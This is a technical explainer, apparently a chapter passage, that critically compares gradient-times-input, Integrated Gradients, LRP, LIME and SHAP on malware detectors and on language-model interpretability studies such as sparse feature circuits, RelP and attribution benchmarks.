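The weather researchers checked their relevances by replacing one variable at a time and rerunning the forecast. A deletion test checks a whole ranking by removing the highest-ranked features and measuring how far the score falls. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) ran this test on six explanation methods in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, and the raw gradient did much better on Android apps than it should have.

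### Six methods and a neural Drebin

The Android detector Drebin+ uses the same strings as Drebin, coded as 0 or 1, but replaces the linear classifier with a neural network that has two hidden layers of 200 units. It was trained on three quarters of Drebin's 129,013 apps. On the rest, it found 92.4% of the malware, and 92.6% of the apps it flagged were malicious.

If the network assigns an app x to class c, the test sets the k features with the highest relevance to zero and records the new output for that class:

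DA(k) = f_c(x with its k highest-ranked features set to 0)

Warnecke and colleagues average this over many apps, plot it against k and report the area under the curve. A good explanation makes the curve drop early, so a lower area is better.

In the six-feature Android detector from earlier, the two features with the steepest slopes are a web address and a permission. The app has neither, so deleting them leaves the score at 0.4. Gradient-times-input ranks SEND_SMS first, and deleting that permission alone lowers the score to −0.8.

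The second measure is sparsity, because an analyst can read only a short list. The researchers scale the relevances to lie between −1 and 1. For each r from 0 to 1, they then count the share of features with a scaled relevance between −r and r, and again take the area under the curve. If the scaling divides by the largest absolute relevance, this area has a simple form:

sparsity = 1 − average of (|relevance| / largest |relevance|)

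A higher value means fewer features stand out. The table gives both measures for Drebin+, along with the overlap between the top ten features in repeated runs and the computing time without a GPU.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.847 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.846 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
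| LRP, ε-rule | 0.474 | 0.846 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.757 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.681 | 0.42 | 4.6 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.783 | 0.26 | 9.1 |

The three methods that use the network's internals did best on every measure except time, where LIME was faster than Integrated Gradients. The times for LIME, LEMNA and SHAP exclude the time spent making the altered copies and running the network on them. LIME and LEMNA used only 500 copies per app, a tenth of the LIME software's default, so some of their instability comes from the small sample.

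SHAP had a further problem with benign apps. For one of them, it gave every feature a relevance of zero. Its copies lack some of the app's features, and a benign app usually stays benign when it loses features at random, so there was little change for the method to explain. Warnecke and colleagues found that an explanation can work if as few as 5% of the copies switch class, but only 31% of the benign apps reached even that. (The paper also prints 24.2% and 32.6% for this share, but 31% fits its overall total best.)

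### Why did the raw gradient pass?

The steepest slopes should belong mostly to strings that the app lacks. Those features are already zero, so setting them to zero changes nothing. The raw gradient's curve should therefore have been nearly flat, with an area closer to SHAP's 0.891, but its area was 0.472, practically the same as LRP's.

In a ReLU network, LRP's ε-rule gives the same relevances as gradient-times-input. The paper defines the method in the row labelled "Gradients" as the plain slope, without multiplying it by the input. Warnecke's 2024 dissertation, *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, describes the same experiment. It defines the slope and its product with the input separately, and lists only the slope among the methods tested. iNNvestigate, the software toolbox the researchers used, also lists the product as a separate method.

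The results for the other three detectors offer some clues. Mimicus+ examines PDF documents using 135 features, each coded as 0 or 1. DAMD, another Android detector, reads an app's code instruction by instruction, and VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in source code. DAMD and VulDeePecker represent each instruction or word as a list of learned numbers instead of a 0 or 1.

| Detector | Deletion: Gradients | Deletion: LRP | Sparsity: Gradients | Sparsity: LRP |
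|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.472 | 0.474 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| DAMD | 0.858 | 0.504 | 0.949 | 0.964 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.856 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.827 |

LRP's reported sparsity on Drebin+ is 0.846, which is too low for a calculation over the whole vocabulary. LRP gives every absent feature a relevance of zero, and an average app has only 48 of about 545,000 features. If the scaling leaves zeros at zero, the average scaled relevance for such an app could not exceed 0.0001, so its sparsity would be above 0.9999. The calculation therefore seems to have covered only the features present in each app. The gradient's sparsity is also 0.846, which suggests the same restriction.

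The DAMD results are evidence that the researchers did not multiply the gradient by the input everywhere. If they had, the two methods should have agreed on DAMD as well, at least if its network uses ReLUs, but their values are far apart, at 0.858 and 0.504.

Most likely, Warnecke and colleagues used the raw slopes but ranked only the features present in each app. This fits an example in the paper, where the Gradients and SHAP explanations of a benign app list the same nine strings, including a web address that looks specific to that app. When features are 0 or 1, this restriction to present features gives exactly the same ranking as gradient-times-input. However, neither the paper nor the dissertation mentions the restriction, so their descriptions don't settle whether it was used.

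If this reading is right, the first two rows of the table are good results for gradient-times-input, not evidence about raw gradients over a full vocabulary. Integrated Gradients improved the deletion score on Drebin+ only from about 0.47 to 0.446, and it took 13 times as long because it averaged the gradient over 64 steps.

### What deletion leaves untested

A deletion curve depends only on the order of the features. In the earlier RBF detector example, the product had the wrong sign for one of three features but ranked them correctly, so its deletion curve would not reveal the error. The test cannot check l1-normalised shares either.

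Deletion also cannot test whether a feature's absence matters to the detector. If a detector flags an app partly because it lacks LAUNCHER, an explanation measured from the average app may rank that absence near the top. Deleting the feature would only set a zero to zero, so the explanation would fail the test. The same problem applies to the absent code calls in the Anchor rule that Fan and colleagues print. Checking an absence would require adding the missing feature and rerunning the detector.

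The test favours methods that share its reference input. On a linear detector, setting a feature to zero lowers the score by exactly weight times value, so no ranking can lower the score faster than gradient-times-input. That is a fair result if an analyst wants to know what would happen without a feature, but it doesn't justify choosing zero as the reference, because the test already uses zero. Warnecke suggests replacing features with a neutral value suited to the task instead, and the original study did something like this for DAMD by replacing instructions with one that does nothing.

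Deleting strings one at a time also creates apps that could hardly exist. A copy can lose the request for the SEND_SMS permission and still contain the code that uses it. The network wasn't trained on such combinations, so its score may fall because the input is unusual. LIME and SHAP use similar altered copies, which Warnecke and colleagues report are easy to tell apart from real data. Someone who wanted to hide a biased model could detect these copies and use a harmless model to classify them.

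Benign apps probably show the effect most clearly. According to Warnecke and colleagues, Drebin+ classifies several of them as benign based on the touchscreen entry, LAUNCHER and the INTERNET permission. All three are also common in malware, and the researchers consider the combination an artefact of the dataset, in which about 96% of apps are benign. If the averages cover a representative sample, an area below 0.5 means that deletion overturned many benign classifications, presumably by removing strings like these. Losing its touchscreen entry does not make a real app malicious, but the explanation is still right about the network, which is all a deletion test can establish.

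I would use the test to reject bad explanations, not to choose among good ones. If a method is meant to identify which features present in the input drove a decision, and removing them barely changes the score, something is wrong with the explanation. A difference of 0.03 between two methods is much weaker evidence that one is better than the other.

### Agreement between explanations

Comparing explanations with each other avoids the unrealistic inputs. Warnecke and colleagues did this with surrogate models, training networks with one, two and three layers to imitate Drebin+ and explaining them all with LRP. On average, a surrogate's top ten features shared about seven with the original's, while the surrogates shared about 8.5 with each other. For Mimicus+, the overlap was only about 5.5.

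In 2018, Melis and colleagues explained their random forest through a smooth surrogate model. If neural networks that imitate another neural network differ from it in three of the top ten features, a smooth surrogate for a forest could easily differ in more.

*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) compared explanation methods on a detector of malicious circuits hidden in computer chips. The detector describes each logic gate by five numbers, such as its distance from the nearest input of the chip. LIME's and SHAP's rankings of the five features had an average correlation of only 0.30 across 11,392 gates. With so few features, the disagreement can't come from sparsity or from absent features crowding out present ones.

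Computing the gradient was seven times as fast as running SHAP. Whitten and colleagues write that it gave the same feature weights as SHAP and LIME, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.30 between those two. The detector also consists of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so the gradients must have come from some approximation. Whitten and colleagues prefer explanations in terms an engineer already uses, such as an unusually large number of inputs feeding a gate near the chip's output. That seems reasonable here, since someone has to sort through the gates the detector flags, and more than half of them are harmless.

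### Two measures of evenness

Explanations might also help predict how easily a detector can be fooled. An attacker can add harmless features to a malicious app until the detector accepts it. If the detector relies on only a few features, a few additions may be enough to outweigh them. Melis and colleagues (2020) tested whether detectors are harder to fool when relevance is spread more evenly across features.

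They used two measures of evenness. For the first, they sort an app's m relevances by absolute value and let F(k) be the share of the total that belongs to the k largest. Then

E₁ = 2/(m − 1) × (m − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(m))

This is 0 if one feature has all the relevance and 1 if all features have equal amounts. The second measure compares the average absolute relevance with the largest:

E₂ = ‖r‖₁ / (m × largest |r|)

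After l1 normalisation, this is simply 1 divided by m times the largest share. Two detectors might explain the same three-feature app like this:

| | Shares | F(1), F(2), F(3) | E₁ | E₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60%, −25%, 15% | 0.60, 0.85, 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Detector B | 40%, −35%, 25% | 0.40, 0.75, 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

E₂ is also 1 minus the sparsity measure of Warnecke and colleagues, provided that both cover the same features and the scaling divides by the largest relevance. Warnecke and colleagues treat a low E₂ as a strength, while Melis and colleagues treat it as a warning sign. These views are compatible because the two groups compare different things. Warnecke and colleagues compare explanation methods on one detector, where a short list of relevant features is easier to read. Melis and colleagues use one explanation method to compare decisions and detectors, and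 a short list may then mean that a decision depends on too few features.

The choice of m strongly affects both evenness measures when inputs are sparse. Melis and colleagues state that they set m to 1,000. For an app with 43 equally relevant features, the other 957 relevances would then be zero, and both measures would be about 0.04 instead of 1, so they would mostly reflect the size of the app. But the values they print for two malware samples fit m = 43 and m ≈ 204, presumably the number of strings in each app, so 1,000 was probably an upper limit.

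### Five classifiers, two collections

The study covered a linear support vector machine like Drebin's, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, logistic regression, ridge regression and Sec-SVM. Ridge regression is a linear method that penalises large weights. Sec-SVM is a linear support vector machine whose designers capped every weight, typically at 0.25, to make it harder to fool. The researchers used Drebin's collection and Tesseract, a newer set of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016.

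An app's robustness score averages e^(−loss) over simulated attacks that add different numbers of features. The loss is small if the detector still confidently flags the altered app, so a score near 1 means high resistance. Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware than the other detectors when not under attack, but fooling it took more than 20 added features on average.

For each classifier, Melis and colleagues then correlated robustness with evenness across malicious apps. The raw gradient of a linear classifier is the same for every app, so its evenness is constant and no correlation exists. Gradient-times-input varies between apps, and on linear classifiers it equals Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros. The table gives the Pearson correlations for gradient-times-input, using the first evenness measure.

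| Linear classifier | Drebin's apps | Tesseract's apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |

All the correlations are weaker on the newer apps, and they are very weak for ridge regression, at only 0.10 with the second measure. The paper's text gives p-values below 0.01 for all classifiers on Tesseract, but its table does not support this for ridge regression. The other p-values suggest that the correlations were computed from about 100 apps. With that many apps, the p-value would be roughly 0.07 for a correlation of 0.18 and 0.32 for a correlation of 0.10.

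The RBF classifier allows a comparison with the raw gradient. On Drebin's apps, the first measure's correlation was 0.80 for gradient-times-input, 0.89 for Integrated Gradients and 0.04 for the raw gradient. On Tesseract, the raw gradient's correlation was −0.78, so apps with more even slopes were easier to disguise. The second measure's correlations on Tesseract also had opposite signs, 0.66 for gradient-times-input and −0.58 for the raw gradient.

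Melis and colleagues reasonably conclude that the raw gradient is unreliable for this purpose. It did carry some information on Drebin's apps, with a rank correlation of 0.41 for the first measure and a coefficient of 0.72 for the second. An engineer who had only the Drebin results might have trusted it and been misled on the newer apps.

### From present features to added ones

It is surprising that these explanations help predict robustness, because the attack adds features that the app lacks, and gradient-times-input gives all of those zero. For a linear detector, the number of additions needed to evade it depends on the score and on the negative weights of absent features. Neither appears in the explanation after l1 normalisation removes the size of the score.

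Suppose a detector has a bias of −0.6 and every harmless feature an attacker could add has a weight of −0.5. One malicious app has two features with weights of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.6. Another has two features with weights of 1.2, which gives a score of 1.8. Both explanations assign 50% to each feature, but the attacker must add two harmless features to bring the first app's score below zero and four to do the same for the second.

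Something similar may explain the results for two real apps in the paper. Melis and colleagues say that evasion takes more additions when the explanation is more even. This is true when they compare Sec-SVM with the RBF classifier on the same app, but not when they compare different apps.

| Malware sample | Classifier | Largest share | E₁ | E₂ | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | Sec-SVM | 3.51% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 31 |
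| Plankton | Sec-SVM | 0.93% | 0.63 | 0.53 | 39 |
| Plankton | RBF | 1.89% | 0.61 | 0.26 | 31 |

Under Sec-SVM, the Plankton sample has a less even explanation than the FakeInstaller sample but still needs more additions. Several features tie for the largest share in each Sec-SVM explanation, presumably because their weights have reached the cap. If the cap is 0.25, the l1 norm is about 7 for the FakeInstaller sample and 27 for the Plankton sample, so an attacker has far more evidence to outweigh in the Plankton sample.

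It makes sense that evenness predicts resistance when comparing different classifiers. Sec-SVM caps all weights, including those of features the app lacks. The cap evens out the relevances of present features and also limits how much any added feature can lower the score, so an even explanation is a sign that absent features are limited too. With a cap of 0.25, the second app in the example would need at least eight additions instead of four.

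The reported correlations, however, compare apps under a single classifier, where nearly the same harmless features are available to every app. The classifier's score more plausibly explains the correlations, because malware with many suspicious features tends to have both a high score and relevance spread over many features. Melis and colleagues do not separate the effect of the score from that of the spread. If the score accounts for most of the correlation, an engineer could use it to predict robustness without computing an explanation.

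The raw gradient contains the slopes of the absent features, which the attack depends on, but evenness summarizes them poorly because it ignores their signs. Adding a feature with a large positive slope makes the app look more malicious, which is useless to an attacker, yet that slope affects evenness as much as an equally large negative one.

Melis and colleagues defend their measures mainly as needing less computation than simulating the attack. Gradient-times-input needs one gradient per app, whereas the simulation can take thousands of steps. They also propose training detectors with a penalty for uneven relevances. If that penalty used only the explanations of malicious apps, it would not directly limit the weights of features found only in benign apps, which are the features an attacker would most want to add.

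## Language models: the same product on words and hidden features

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the entries of its vocabulary. Given a text, it computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient-times-input can explain why it predicted "are" rather than "is", just as it explains why an Android detector predicted "malware" rather than "benign". But the inputs differ, because the language model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training, hardly any of which are zero.

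### One relevance per word

An embedding with 768 entries has 768 slopes, but a reader wants one relevance for the word. The usual solution is the dot product of the token's embedding e with the gradient:

relevance of a token = e · ∇f, with the slopes taken for the entries of e

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the log-probability of the output, summed over its tokens, as the score f.

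Suppose a model with two-entry embeddings has read "The keys", and f is its score for "are" minus its score for "is".

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Dot product | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (3, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| keys | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0 | 2.24 |

The dot product gives all the relevance to "The", although the gradient for "keys" is ten times as long. If the embedding of "key" is (−1, 2), replacing "keys" with "key" changes the embedding by (−2, 0), and the gradient predicts that f falls by 4, so "keys" clearly matters. Its relevance is zero because the dot product measures its contribution relative to the zero vector, and moving from there to (1, 2) happens to leave f unchanged.

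A vector of zeros doesn't represent a missing word the way a zero in an Android app's feature vector represents a missing feature. It still occupies a place in the sentence, and it may not be the embedding of any token. Its position among the embeddings is also arbitrary. Adding (1, 0) to every embedding, a shift like the one Kindermans and colleagues applied to digits, would raise the relevance of "keys" from 0 to 2.

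The original argument for multiplying doesn't apply here either, because the gradient for the embedding of "keys" has no entries for absent words that multiplication could remove. Absent words get entries only if the look-up is written as a one-hot vector, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, multiplied by the table of embeddings. Each token's slope is then the dot product of its embedding with the gradient. For "key", this slope is −4. Gradient-times-input on the one-hot vector keeps only the slope for "keys", which is zero, as before.

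Miglani and colleagues recommend a reference that fits the context, such as another city in place of "Palm Coast" in a sentence about where someone lives. Replacing only "Palm" would leave the name of a city that doesn't exist.

Dot products are practical because, unlike gradient lengths, they have signs and can be added. If a model splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending", the scores of the two tokens can be added to score the whole word. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) sum token relevances this way in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, though their main results use Integrated Gradients. They found that next-word prediction in five language models relied most on the latest and the earliest words of the text.

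### Planted cues

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested which method identifies the words a model really uses. They used two collections of film reviews, one short and one long, and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added 20% more examples to each collection, containing invented tokens that determined the label, so the correct answer was known. In the simplest version, one token decided the class. In the second, a token counted only if another was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decided the class.

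The models were BERT, which reads all the words of a text together, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads them one after another. After training on the planted examples, both were at least 99.7% accurate on texts with cues. Models trained without the planted examples were right half the time, so no other words in those texts could have revealed the answer.

Each method then ranked the words of every test text. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were cues, using the top word for a single cue and the top two for a pair. The figures are averages over the three collections and, for pairs, over both kinds of pair.

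| Method | BERT, one cue | BERT, two cues | LSTM, one cue | LSTM, two cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients from zeros | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients from a placeholder token | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

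On BERT, the raw gradient found nearly every cue, while gradient-times-input missed more than half. On the LSTM, gradient-times-input did better. When cues come in pairs, finding a share near 0.5 can mean that a method ranks one cue at the top and the other far down. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap on BERT is too large and consistent to dismiss.

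Raw-gradient results also depend on how the gradient's entries are combined into one number. Averaging the entries instead of taking the gradient's length lowered the share on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative entries cancelled.

Integrated Gradients from zeros matched gradient-times-input on BERT to two decimals in all nine tests, whether it explained the score or the probability. Bastings and colleagues don't explain this match, which is odd for such a nonlinear model, but layer normalisation could. Before its first layer, BERT subtracts the mean of each token's vector and divides by its spread, so halving the vector has almost no effect. If the researchers took the gradient before this step, the score was flat along almost the whole path from zero. The gradient would then be at right angles to the vector, as it is for "keys" in the example, and the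 dot product would be practically zero for every word. Both methods would be ranking words by tiny values that come from the small constant added to prevent division by zero. This would not affect the length of the gradient.

If that is right, the test is better evidence about using vectors of zeros as a reference for BERT than about multiplication in general. Using the placeholder token as the reference gave better results than zeros, but still much worse results than the gradient's length.

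### Swapping a hidden value

Researchers also want to know which parts of a language model produced its output. The direct method is to run the model on one text, replace a single hidden value with its value from another text, and see how the output changes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measure the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If replacing a neuron's value changes this difference a lot, the neuron helps the model choose the verb.

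Every replacement needs another run, which is too slow for millions of hidden values. Attribution patching estimates them all from one run on each text and a single backward pass for the gradient:

estimated change = ∇f(a) · (a_other − a)

Here a is the hidden value in the first text and a_other is its value in the second. This formula is gradient-times-input with the second text as the reference input and the sign reversed. The sign differs because gradient-times-input gives the contribution of keeping a, whereas attribution patching predicts the effect of replacing it. The estimate for replacing "keys" with "key" was the same calculation on an embedding. When there is no second text, Marks and colleagues set a_other to zero, which gives −a · ∇f(a), the ordinary product with its sign reversed.

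A second text can replace the meaningless zero as the baseline, since "key" is a real alternative to "keys". The explanation then covers only what differs between the two texts. If both mention a teacher, the explanation largely omits how the model uses that fact.

The estimate is still a straight-line approximation. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most hidden features but too low in the earliest parts of the model. In their experiments, they instead used Integrated Gradients with ten steps.

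### Sparse features bring the old problem back

Single hidden values are often hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden vector h as a sum of many possible features, few of which are active at once:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is how active feature i is in this text. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h accurately, with a penalty on the total activity. For the small language model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used 64 features per entry of the hidden vector, or 32,768 in all.

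This input is also sparse, with zero now meaning that a feature is inactive. Even an inactive feature i has a slope, vᵢ · ∇f(h), which is non-zero unless the feature's direction vᵢ is at right angles to the gradient. Suppose, as before, that the hidden vector for "keys" is (1, 2), the gradient is (2, −1), and "key" gives (−1, 2).

| Feature | Direction | Activity in "keys" | Activity in "key" | Slope | Relevance, reference zero | Relevance, reference "key" |
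|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Singular | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Noun | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

The feature "legal term" has the steepest slope but is inactive in both texts, so multiplying its slope by its activity gives zero, as with "lottery" in the spam filter. The products for individual features also show that the whole-vector dot product of zero for "keys" was the sum of +2 for "plural" and −2 for "noun".

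With "key" as the reference, the inactive feature "singular" gets half of the total relevance of 4. This seems right, since "are" fits partly because nothing in the text signals a singular. Using a paired text as the reference can therefore assign relevance to an absent feature, which would get none with a zero reference. Only absences that distinguish the two texts are included, so the list is much shorter than a ranking of raw slopes.

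Marks and colleagues tested their rankings by keeping the top features and setting all others to their averages. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia's ability to match verbs to subjects, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because a single error term can contain a whole vector of information that the autoencoder did not capture.

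They also used the features to repair a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses on examples in which gender always matched profession. A person reviewed the features that influenced the classifier and removed those related to gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining. Removing neurons in a similar way reached only 75.5%, even with help from balanced data. This is stronger evidence than a plausible list of features, because the corrections worked on people whose gender did not match their profession as it had in the training examples.

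### A modified gradient

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks that process each word separately. Earlier work ranked the entries of a block's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues instead ranked the values inside the block, and needed about 100 times fewer neurons for the same task.

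They closed most of the remaining gap with RelP (relevance patching), which multiplies a hidden value by a modified gradient. The model's output stays the same, but RelP changes how slopes pass backwards through it:

- It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant. Doubling a vector would then double the result, so the slope in the vector's own direction no longer vanishes.
- It replaces the slope of each curved unit with the ratio of its output to its input, as LRP does.
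- It holds the attention weights, which determine how much one word draws on another, constant.
- Where the model multiplies two values, it halves the slopes for both.

The last rule corrects the double counting in the earlier example of two Android permissions, where the products added up to 6 instead of 3. It halves the slopes, so each permission's product is 1.5.

On Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen by RelP were almost enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb. Replacing those neurons with their average values almost eliminated the model's preference for the right form. RelP did better than Integrated Gradients in nearly all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten. However, the sentences all came from four simple templates, which may make a small set of neurons easier to find.

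### The product on a benchmark

Later in 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues described attribution patching in *Matryoshka Attribution* as gradient-times-input rediscovered under a new name. They compared it with other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 pairings of four language models with tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks the model's attention heads and processing blocks. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts, replaces the values of the others with those from a second text, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains.

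The main score, CPR, is the area under this curve as the share of parts kept grows from 0.1% to 100%. A random order scores about 0.25. Scores above 1 are possible because replacing parts that work against the right answer can make the preference stronger than in the intact model. A second measure, compactness, counts how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives small sets of parts more weight. These are averages on the benchmark's validation data:

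| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Gradient-times-input did badly, with a CPR between 0.25 and 0.32 on seven of the 12 pairs, hardly better than a random order. Integrated Gradients did much better with ten steps than with five, but 30 steps brought no further gain.

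The result for RelP is surprising because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which has the same first author, calls RelP the best method on this benchmark. The later figures don't support that claim, but they don't refute the result with 200 neurons either, because they are for heads and whole blocks, which are much larger than neurons.

The size of the component being replaced seems to matter for gradient-times-input too. When the researchers used it to rank single neurons and sparse autoencoder features on eight further tasks with Llama, its average CPR was close to that of Integrated Gradients with ten steps (1.49 against 1.47 for neurons, and 1.13 against 1.20 for features). Perhaps replacing one neuron, unlike replacing a whole block, is a small enough change for a linear approximation to be accurate. Integrated Gradients was still clearly better at finding small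 sets, with a compactness of 0.60 against 0.48 for neurons and 0.57 against 0.45 for features.

Matryoshka attribution learns its ranking over many training steps. Each step draws a random number k, partly replaces the parts outside the current top k with their values from the second text, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. The adjustment is based on gradient-times-input, calculated in the partly altered model. The final scores therefore reflect gradients from many mixtures of the two texts, whereas plain gradient-times-input uses the gradient at only one point.

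The method's lead in CPR calls for some caution, because it trains on the same kind of replacement that the benchmark uses for scoring, and it barely beats Integrated Gradients on compactness. It takes little compute, since 500 backward passes were enough for a whole task. But it produces one ranking for the task, so explaining the model's answer to a particular question requires another method.

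### Comparing 239 models

Gradient-times-input remains attractive when there are many models to examine. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used it in *ABLE* to compare 239 language models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For every answer option, they calculated the relevance of each word in the question to the option's log-probability. They then compressed each model's relevances from all the questions into a short list of numbers to use as the model's fingerprint.

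Wang and colleagues chose the product because it takes only one forward and one backward pass per sample, and because its simple form let them analyse mathematically how stable the fingerprints are. The signs also help, because different models split words into different tokens. They spread each token's relevance evenly over its characters, then add up the characters' relevances for each word, so that all the models have relevances for the same words.

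The fingerprints predicted whether two models were related, for instance because one was a further-trained version of the other, with 86.7% accuracy. The best rival method reached 81.5% but scored slightly higher on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold (0.911 against 0.906). In a second test, the fingerprints helped choose which model should answer a question. The chosen model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for an existing method and 60.5% for always using the best single model.

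Identifying related models this way doesn't require the relevances to be correct explanations. If gradient-times-input assigns too much relevance to the same word in two related models, the shared error makes their fingerprints more alike and helps identify them as related. But the same error would mislead an analyst who uses the relevances to learn why a model gave an answer.
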